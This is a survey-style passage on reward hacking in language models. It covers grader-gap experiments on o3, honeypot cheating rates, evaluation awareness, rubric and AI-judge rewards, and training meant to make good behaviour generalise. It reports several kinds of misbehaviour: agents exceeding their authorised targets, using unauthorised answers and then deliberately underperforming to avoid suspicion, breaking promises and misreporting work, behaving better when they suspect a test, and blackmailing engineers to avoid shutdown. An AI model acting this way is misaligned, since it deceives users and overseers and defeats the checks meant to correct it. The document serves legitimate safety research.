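*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classifies reward hacks by what they exploit. A policy can exaggerate surface features such as length, invent reasoning that looks sound, exploit a judge's blind spots, or interfere with the tests, logs and tools the grader uses.

Several tests from 2026 measured how often released models cheat or exceed their authorisation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which an agent faces a very hard or impossible task and may go beyond its authorised target. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports results for Anthropic's Claude models on honeypots, tasks that offer an obvious way to cheat. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told GPT-6 Astra that its own chess ability was being tested and left a chess engine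 available to it.

| Test | Model | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Going beyond the authorised target | GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards | 48% |
| Going beyond the authorised target | GPT-6 Astra | 0% |
| Cheating on honeypots | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 30% |
| Cheating on honeypots | Claude Fable 5.2 | about 10% |
| Using the chess engine | GPT-6 Astra | 20 of 20 games |

Rates are comparable only within the same test. GPT-6 Astra never exceeded its target in OpenAI's test but used the engine in every chess game, so a low rate on one test is weak evidence of a low rate on another.

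Hoang doubts that using the engine was cheating. The prompt referred to "your ability", and a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. When Hoang added a file defining ability as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, Astra did not use the engine in any of five games. This is a fair objection to calling the original behaviour a hack. But Astra did not mention the engine in its final report for any of the 20 games, so a user who read only the report would have overestimated its chess skill.

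### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Some models discuss their graders in their written reasoning. In one test, a late version of OpenAI's o3 had to give a random odd number, but a stray block of data showed a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. Written reasoning doesn't reveal every case, though. On tests designed to provoke such behaviour, two versions of o3 took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of transcripts but mentioned graders in only 30% to 32%.

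Putting a grader's preference in the prompt is also an unreliable way to detect reward-seeking, because a capable model may recognise the conflict between the grader and the user as a test. One model sided with the user because it expected graders to reward that, so its reward-seeking looked like loyalty to the user.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed models' beliefs by training them. The study was a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. It worked as follows:

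1. The researchers chose a harmless question of coding style, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a one-line expression called a comprehension.
2. A language model wrote about 4,600 documents, including articles, memos and training manuals, set in a fictional world where the grader rewards comprehensions. It wrote about as many in which a rival authority prefers loops. The rival was the community of users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law.
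3. The researchers trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used comprehensions.

The documents describe what each authority wants but never show an AI acting on it, so the model has no behaviour to imitate. If $R_1$ is the share of comprehensions when the grader wants them, and $R_2$ is the share when the grader wants loops and the rival wants comprehensions, the grader gap is

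$$R_1 - R_2.$$

Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its solutions and the second in 40%. The gap is then 30 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both authorities would have a gap of 0, and one that followed the rival would have a negative gap.

The documents need to describe two authorities with opposing preferences. In early experiments, they described only one, and the results were about the same whichever one it was. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership began to use comprehensions after learning that EU law required them, because it inferred that the leadership would endorse the law. Similarly, a model could follow a grader's preference because it assumes users share it. Documents that say users want the opposite rule out that explanation.

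For averages across several tests, the researchers measured the gap in log-odds:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

This makes changes near 0% or 100% comparable with changes in the middle. A rise from 50% to 60% and one from 90% to 93% both multiply the odds by about 1.5, so they count about equally.

### The grader's growing influence on o3

The researchers applied this method to four checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. All four came from an o3 reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint, they trained 36 copies, one for each combination of three style questions, six pairs of authorities and two directions.

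Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whether the rival was users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The gap stayed flat or changed much less when the documents pitted two of these rivals against each other, so greater responsiveness to authorities in general can't alone explain the rise. The rise was clear on short Python problems but weaker and less consistent on some other tests, including one with more realistic programming exercises.

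The team repeated the experiment with honesty instead of style, because style is harmless. One set of documents said that the grader rewards completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The agent then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its programming task. The table shows how often the agent broke its promise.

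| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

After learning that the leadership wanted honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it had before seeing any documents. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty nearly stopped the behaviour. In a transcript the researchers picked as an illustration, the model recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that its grade would depend on passing the tests, made the promise and broke it.

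After either set of documents, the early checkpoint broke its promise much less often than before. The researchers suspect that both sets drew attention to honesty, so the gap between the conditions is more informative than either rate alone. The gap was also much larger for the late checkpoint in a second test, where the agent had to falsify regulatory reports to avoid bad consequences.

### Checking the measurement

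Nobody knows in advance which authority a model like o3 follows, so Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models whose training was known. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models it had trained on coding tasks where tampering with the tests earned reward. The table shows the grader gap for comprehensions on short Python problems, averaged over the three rivals.

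| Model | Before reward-hacking training | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned, so the larger gaps suggest a broader tendency to satisfy graders. From training the two models, Redwood also had the impression that gpt-oss-120b became more strongly reward-seeking than Kimi did. The gap usually grew on other coding tests as well, though less clearly for Kimi.

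The researchers also trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified which authority each copy had been trained to please. On the other three tests, the copy trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader. Training had shifted it towards users, but the researchers think the training was too weak to overcome the original model's preference for the grader. The method is therefore more reliable for comparing two versions of a model than for determining which authority a single model follows.

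The o3 result is also limited because it comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks. The researchers had to adjust the documents and training extensively before the method worked, so a gap of zero in a new model could just mean that the documents had not changed its beliefs. The team did not check broadly for other changes that training on the documents might cause. The researchers examined several other explanations for the rise, including that later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better, and found none that accounted for it. The flat results for pairs without the grader also count against the idea that later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better.

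### From reward hacking to wider misbehaviour

The larger gaps in Redwood's models suggest that learning to hack rewards can change a model's behaviour beyond the hacks themselves. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) is the best-known evidence that this change can be harmful. According to Højmark and colleagues' summary, rewarding a model for overt hacks also increased misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because the training never directly rewarded the wider misbehaviour. One explanation is that the model learns to treat the grader's approval and the real task as separate targets.

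Inoculation prompting is a partial remedy. Developers tell the model during training that the exploit is acceptable, so rewarding the exploit no longer teaches the model to act against its instructions. The model can still generalise badly, however. Dubiński and colleagues warned in 2026 that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment, so that it appears only when something in the context triggers it.

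Penalising the misbehaviour has a similar weakness, because a reward-seeking model may learn only that a particular grader checks for it. In earlier experiments by some of the same OpenAI and Apollo researchers, training against covert misbehaviour generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. Højmark and colleagues suggest measuring the grader gap during training, since a sudden rise could be a sign that developers are rewarding behaviour they did not intend, but nobody has yet shown that this works.

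### Awareness of graders inside Claude

Anthropic has studied a related property, grader awareness, by examining its models' internal activity. A model can represent that its work will be graded without this affecting its behavior, so grader awareness alone is not reward-seeking.

In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's system card, reports about 24% for Claude Fable 5 in coding environments with a high risk of grader hacking. In 6% of episodes, the awareness was actively exploitative. These environments were chosen for their risk, so the two models' figures do not show that grader awareness rose.

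When Anthropic suppressed this awareness inside Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the awareness had been helping it earn reward. But the changes were mostly in habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, and Anthropic saw no egregious increase in misaligned behaviour. The awareness was also weaker in ordinary use than in training.

In one of the more worrying cases, Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

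Newer models recognise tests more often. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which an investigator examined the model's internal activity during simulated situations. In 43% of transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how these choices changed, so readers cannot tell whether the model would have behaved worse if it had not suspected a test.

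### Does this apply to finished models?

The most direct evidence comes from unusual models. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, and Redwood's models had been trained on tasks that rewarded cheating. But gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had released for general use, had a gap of 33 points before Redwood trained it to hack. Kimi K2.5 had a gap of only 2 points, which shows that models can differ greatly, although Kimi had less reason to treat OpenAI's leadership as an authority. The documents also primed every model with detailed claims about its grader, but this doesn't explain why models favored the grader, because they read just as much about its rival.

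Visible misbehaviour has fallen in released models, as the rates for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 show, but this does not rule out reward-seeking, because a reward-seeker would also behave well on tests it recognised. Suppose an agent cheats on 40% of the tasks it takes for real work and on none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises a quarter of the tests, its measured cheating rate is 30%. If a later version recognises 90% of them, the measured rate falls to 4%, even though both versions cheat equally often in real work.

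peralice tested this possibility by adding one sentence to a honeypot, telling the model that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the sentence | Cheating with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 cheated less than its predecessor even without the sentence, but its behaviour depended much more on being told about the test. It also exploited a flaw in a programming benchmark that was not designed as a honeypot. Some of its honeypot solutions looked honest at first, but it had misreported the numbers in its own code.

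These results are tentative because peralice did the work in a couple of days and tried the added sentence on only one task. The sentence may also have implied that shortcuts were unwelcome, much as Hoang's definition did in the chess test. If so, a model that follows its user's wishes and one that follows its grader would both cheat less. A better comparison would use two prompts, one saying that someone is measuring the model's behaviour and the other saying that the user wants no shortcuts but nobody will check.

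OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra can show, and reports that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression, without a measured rate.

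A reward-seeker would pass the tests too, so a good score is less reassuring. But this argument is not evidence that any particular model is a reward-seeker, and no test score could refute it. Evidence has to come from changing what a model believes about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changes to match. Højmark and colleagues did not do this with the released version of o3. Comparing that model's grader gap before and after safety training would help show whether the training had weakened its tendency to seek reward or mainly taught it what graders check.

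## Can rules, AI judges or test results replace human ratings?

Human raters can be inconsistent, misled or swayed by flattery, so developers now use written rules, judge models or tests to set part of the reward. These methods differ in which human faults they avoid and which new ones they introduce, but a reward-seeking agent could still learn to exploit any of them.

### AI feedback under written principles

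Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the best-known form of AI feedback in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wrote a short list of principles, such as preferring the less harmful answer, and had a language model apply them in two stages. In the first, the model answered harmful requests, criticised its answers against a principle and rewrote them, and the researchers then trained the model to imitate the rewritten answers. In the second, the model wrote pairs of answers, and a judge model chose the one in each pair that better followed a principle. These AI judgments replaced human ratings of harmlessness, but people still compared answers for helpfulness.

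The comparisons then train a reward model as in ordinary RLHF, except that the judge can give a probability instead of a choice. Suppose the coding agent writes two closing messages and admits in only one that it skipped a test. Applying a principle about honesty, the judge gives the franker one an 80% chance of being better. The loss is then lowest when the reward model scores that message $\log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$ higher than the other, just as if 80% of human raters had chosen it.

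A judge model costs much less than human raters and applies the same instructions to every pair. Developers can read those instructions and, if they change a principle, relabel the whole dataset. But this consistency mainly reduces random error. If the judge accepts a false claim that every test passes, it will make the same mistake in thousands of comparisons. It is also no better at detecting a hidden error message than a person reading the same log.

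Anthropic still trains its models on written principles, but it has changed the document that sets them out. According to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), the earlier constitution relied more on explicit principles and guardrails than on judgement in particular situations. The January 2026 version runs to about 20,000 words, and Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss its use in supervised learning and reinforcement learning. A long document about character covers more situations than a short list of rules, but it leaves more for the model to interpret.

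### Rubric rewards

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trace rubric rewards back to Constitutional AI in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The main difference is that Constitutional AI used one set of principles for every request, while a rubric usually lists criteria for one particular request. A judge model marks each criterion as met ($s_i = 1$) or not ($s_i = 0$), and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met:

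$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) wrote such rubrics for software patches in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*. An AI agent first explored the code so that its criteria could refer to the functions and conventions in use. It then weighted each criterion 1 (nice to have), 2 (important) or 3 (essential). The criteria covered the size of the change, the user's requirements, cheating and how the code should behave when it runs.

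A similar rubric for the 29 February bug could be used to compare a patch that fixes the live renewal function and does little else with a polished fix to the old copy, which no other code uses.

| Criterion | Weight | Plain fix to the live code | Polished fix to the unused copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live code renews these customers on 28 February | 3 | Yes | No |
| New code handles other dates without errors | 2 | Yes | Yes |
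| No existing test weakened or deleted | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Unrelated code left alone | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| New test for 29 February | 2 | No | Yes |
| Closing message names the function and the new date | 2 | No | Yes |
| Documentation updated | 1 | No | Yes |
| Total | 15 | 10 (0.67) | 12 (0.80) |

The polished patch scores higher because the points it earns on the easier criteria more than make up for failing the essential one, even though the program still crashes for every affected customer. If the judge also mistakes the old copy of the function for the live one, the patch gets a perfect score.

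### Comparisons with ordinary reward models

Rubrics are easier to inspect and correct than ordinary reward models, which compress many preferences into one number (*Open Rubric System*, 2026). A developer can see from the table above why the bad patch won and change the rubric.

They can also train better policies, at least for following detailed instructions. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), a language model wrote a checklist for each of 130,000 user requests. A 72-billion-parameter judge then scored answers on every item, with help from small programs for items such as counting letters. The researchers used these scores to choose the better answer in each pair and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the pairs with DPO. For comparison, they also trained the model on pairs ranked by two leading reward models and by the same judge without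 a checklist. The table gives the percentage of requirements met on InFoBench and the percentage of IFEval prompts for which the model followed every instruction under strict scoring.

| What chose the better answer | InFoBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 78.1 | 72.5 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 68.0 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 83.5 | 70.2 |
| Judge without a checklist | 76.1 | 68.9 |
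| Judge with a checklist | 84.1 | 72.6 |

Checklists were the only method that improved results on all five benchmarks in the study. But the Skywork reward model did much better than checklists on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, so the better choice depends on what the developer wants. Early versions of the checklist method also led to reward hacking. Some models wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself, so the researchers had to add a criterion against irrelevant material to every checklist.

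In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics in reinforcement learning with GRPO. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 35.9% after training with AI-written rubrics and 34.8% with human-written ones. It scored 23.9% when trained with a judge that rated each answer from 1 to 10, and 31.7% when the judge could also compare the answer with a reference answer. None of the baselines used a reward model trained on human comparisons. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, was the judge in both training and evaluation, so some of the gain could come from learning that judge's weaknesses.

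Raghavendra and colleagues used their rubrics to choose one of 16 patches for each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a software-engineering benchmark. The table shows the percentage of problems the chosen patch solved, for patches written by two models.

| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6 | 39.6 |
| AI-written tests | 33.6 | 49.0 |
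| Judge without a rubric | 37.1 | 50.2 |
| Judge with a rubric | 40.6 | 54.2 |
| The benchmark's own tests | 51.4 | 65.6 |

Part of the gain may come from extra information, because the rubric's author had explored the code and the judge without a rubric had not. The result also comes from best-of-n selection, in which the policy cannot adapt to the judge.

### Higher scores, worse answers

The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) argues that splitting quality into separate criteria itself protects against reward hacking. It also cites a proof that any fixed, finite list of criteria completely misses some possible true reward. Recent experiments support this limitation more than they support the claim that separate criteria protect against reward hacking.

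Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong judge. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results against the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria on which the trained model had just begun to earn credit and measured the share of that credit that all three panel models rejected.

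| Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training (medicine, science) | New credit rejected, medicine | New credit rejected, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83%, 76% | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92%, 92% | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

A judge that is right about 80% of the time on ordinary answers can therefore be wrong about most of what the policy learns next. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, implied the required content without stating it, or were only roughly on topic.

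Even with the strong judge, training on medical questions made the model's answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics themselves encouraged this, because about 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something and only 9% for being correct or leaving something out. The facts an answer should contain are easy to list, whereas nobody can list every way it could be wrong or too long.

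The team also found a warning sign that doesn't require an outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising almost to the end, so it didn't show when to stop.

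*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal with a different judge, in three repeated training runs. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics raised its coverage of rubric criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, which doctors had written to test whether the answer was right for that patient, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that prompt. Cutting the length of answers by 42% did not help.

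The researchers then grouped the criteria so that a group counts only if the answer meets all its criteria, and gave each group a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit. The trained model then scored 35.0 on coverage and 36.8 on the doctors' criteria, which is better than with the ordinary rubric but still far below the untrained model. Grouping has limits because the groups' points are still added together. In the coding rubric, we could group the first two criteria, the next two and the last three, with 5 points for each group. Both patches would then score 0.67, so the useless patch would tie with the working one instead of beating it.

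AI judges can even reward content that isn't there. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) used GPT-5.5 to delete the content a criterion required from 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training, leaving only generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases where it had credited the full answer, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. On these figures, a policy that omitted the required content would lose only 18% to 30% of that criterion's reward on average.

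In their remedy, the judge gives three scores between 0 and 1, for whether the answer meets the criterion, whether it contains the required content and whether the evidence supports it. The answer earns the lowest of the three. A closing message that reads only "appropriate checks were carried out" might score 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, so it earns 0.1. Their full method improved accuracy on medical research questions by 6 to 20 percentage points over training with an ordinary rubric judge. It also changed the prompts, the weights and the wording of the criteria, so only part of that gain comes from the three scores.

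### Biases of judge models

A judge that compares two answers may favour the one shown first. Developers can correct for this by running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results. If a judge picks answer A 80% of the time when A comes first and 50% when it comes second, they use the average, 65%. Rubric judges usually mark one answer at a time, which avoids this problem, but a bias towards a particular style is harder to remove. Fein and colleagues' audit, described earlier, found both position and style biases in reward models.

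Judges from the same model family can also make the same mistakes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* checked its medical model with a judge from the same family as the training judge and with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Before training, on about a quarter of the doctors' criteria, the related judge passed answers that DeepSeek failed. After training, it did so on nearly half, so a developer who relied on the related judge would have underestimated the damage. Unrelated judges can disagree even more. After rubric training on science questions, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's answers in 90% of comparisons, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred them in 1%. Someone who knows the science would need to check the answers before either figure could be trusted.

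Reward models trained on human comparisons inherit human biases, as the earlier results on agreement and length show. A general-purpose judge may inherit them indirectly, because most such judges are chat models that have gone through preference training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sycophancy, self-praise and verbosity among the ways policies exploit rubric judges. Human raters have similar weaknesses, but a judge could also have learned these preferences from ordinary text.

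In one case at Anthropic, an AI judge worked better than a grader trained on human ratings. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, selected examples of an AI agent behaving well under pressure. Selection by a language model with instructions about what to look for reduced later misbehaviour more than selection by the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF training. They believe the preference model was poor at recognising good behaviour in those situations.

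### What tests cover and what they leave out

Gunjal and colleagues treat a verifiable reward as a rubric with a single criterion that a program can check. The polished patch to the unused copy would earn 0 from the hidden tests, however flattering or confident its closing message is. Tests also give the same patch the same result every time.

Tests miss any problem they don't check for, including a dishonest closing message. Passing them may not be enough to show that the code itself is good. Raghavendra and colleagues examined patches that passed SWE-bench's tests but scored below 0.7 on their rubrics. GPT-5 classified 54% of the failed criteria as useful objections, most often because the patch missed the underlying cause or an unusual case. It classified the other 46% as being of little use, for example because they demanded one particular way of fixing the bug.

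The quality of a verifiable reward also depends on who writes the tests. In the comparison above, selecting patches with AI-written tests gave worse results than using a judge with no rubric, even though a program computed the test results. A program can apply a test consistently even if the test is bad.

Developers can combine the two by multiplying the rubric score by the test result, much as Search-R2 gives credit for useful passages only when the final answer is correct. The plain fix then keeps its 0.67 and the polished one gets 0. A high rubric score can no longer make up for a failed test, but a patch that exploits a gap in the tests still gets its full rubric score.

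### Does good behaviour spread beyond the training examples?

No set of rules or tests covers every situation an agent will meet, so developers need good behaviour to carry over to new situations. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tested whether it does in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They used AI-generated data to write realistic conversations that put pressure on traits such as honesty, openness to correction, fairness and concern for human welfare. For example, a conversation might tempt the model to overstate a scientific conclusion.

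The researchers mixed a small fraction of this data into an otherwise standard reinforcement learning run. The model trained on the traits did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 other benchmarks, including tests of deception, reward hacking and harmful actions by agents. Extra training cannot explain the difference, because the baseline started from the same model and used the same amount of computing for reinforcement learning. When the trait conversations covered only health, the model still improved on tests outside health. When the conversations left out health and science, the model improved on health questions that the researchers graded with doctors' rubrics.

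The trained model also resisted prompts that told it to adopt a harmful persona, but remained just as responsive to prompts that asked for helpful behaviour. After the researchers fine-tuned it on bad medical advice, its behaviour outside medicine worsened far less than a comparison model's. But that comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so the result does not show how much of the protection came from the traits.

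The main result is strong evidence that good behaviour can spread, much as reward hacking can spread into wider misbehaviour. It shows the effect of adding trait data to an ordinary training mix, but not whether that data can replace human ratings. The model's benchmark scores may also have improved partly because it learned what such tests reward.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic studied why earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which was mostly ordinary RLHF chat data without tool use. This training had been enough for chat models but did not generalise to agents. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three such scenarios.

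| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | | 22% |
| AI resists a similar temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| AI resists and explains its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| AI resists and explains its values | 85 million | about 1% |
| AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice examples resembled the test least, yet they worked as well as a closely matching dataset with 28 times as much text. They also gave the best results on a broader audit of the model's behaviour. Their quality depended on a round of AI feedback, in which Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

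In further experiments, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit of the constitutional training persisted through later reinforcement learning. Most of these experiments used imitation instead of rewards, and Kutasov and colleagues don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to hack its rewards on tasks that encourage hacking.

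OpenAI had less success with a similar idea. In March 2026, its paper *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described training a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the right action. After reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, the model behaved no better on tests of agents than one trained on documents about misbehaving AIs or one trained on neither set. The result could differ from Anthropic's because OpenAI used different documents, or because its model had no later safety training that could have built on them.

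Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies models' internal workings, was more cautious in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general observation rather than a measurement, and it is compatible with the 44 improved benchmarks because a model can improve on average while a particular trait still fails to appear in a new kind of task. It is safest to test a coding agent's honesty in long coding tasks rather than infer it from the agent's honesty in chat.

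### Where people remain

People still write most of the standards, with help from AI. People led the writing of Claude's constitution, but Askell and colleagues also list several Claude models as authors. Human knowledge also improves rubrics that an AI writes. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, AI-written rubrics led to scores of 35.9% when the AI writing them could see a reference answer and 32.0% when it could not. Jagadeesh and colleagues say their traits are a starting point for research and that society should decide which values AI systems ultimately have.

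People are also needed to check AI judges, because a judge that supplies the reward can't be used to find its own blind spots. The researchers could detect the decline in medical answers with the doctors' criteria only because they had kept those criteria out of training. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with human experts before relying on it, and found that it agreed with the experts about as much as the experts agreed with each other.

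Some research may need less human involvement. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that AI agents developed training methods against ten faults, including deception and sycophancy. Their best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But public benchmarks already existed for these faults. According to the paper, automation is riskier where success is hard to judge, because people could misjudge the results and miss an AI's errors.

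Someone also has to decide what to do when rules conflict or turn out to be wrong. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* that Claude's constitution gives the final say to Anthropic's "legitimate decision-making processes". The coding agent's tests and rubric both require renewal on 28 February because a person wrote that date in the bug report. If the customers' contracts set the renewal date as 1 March, every grader built from that report will reward the wrong date until somebody who knows the contracts corrects it.
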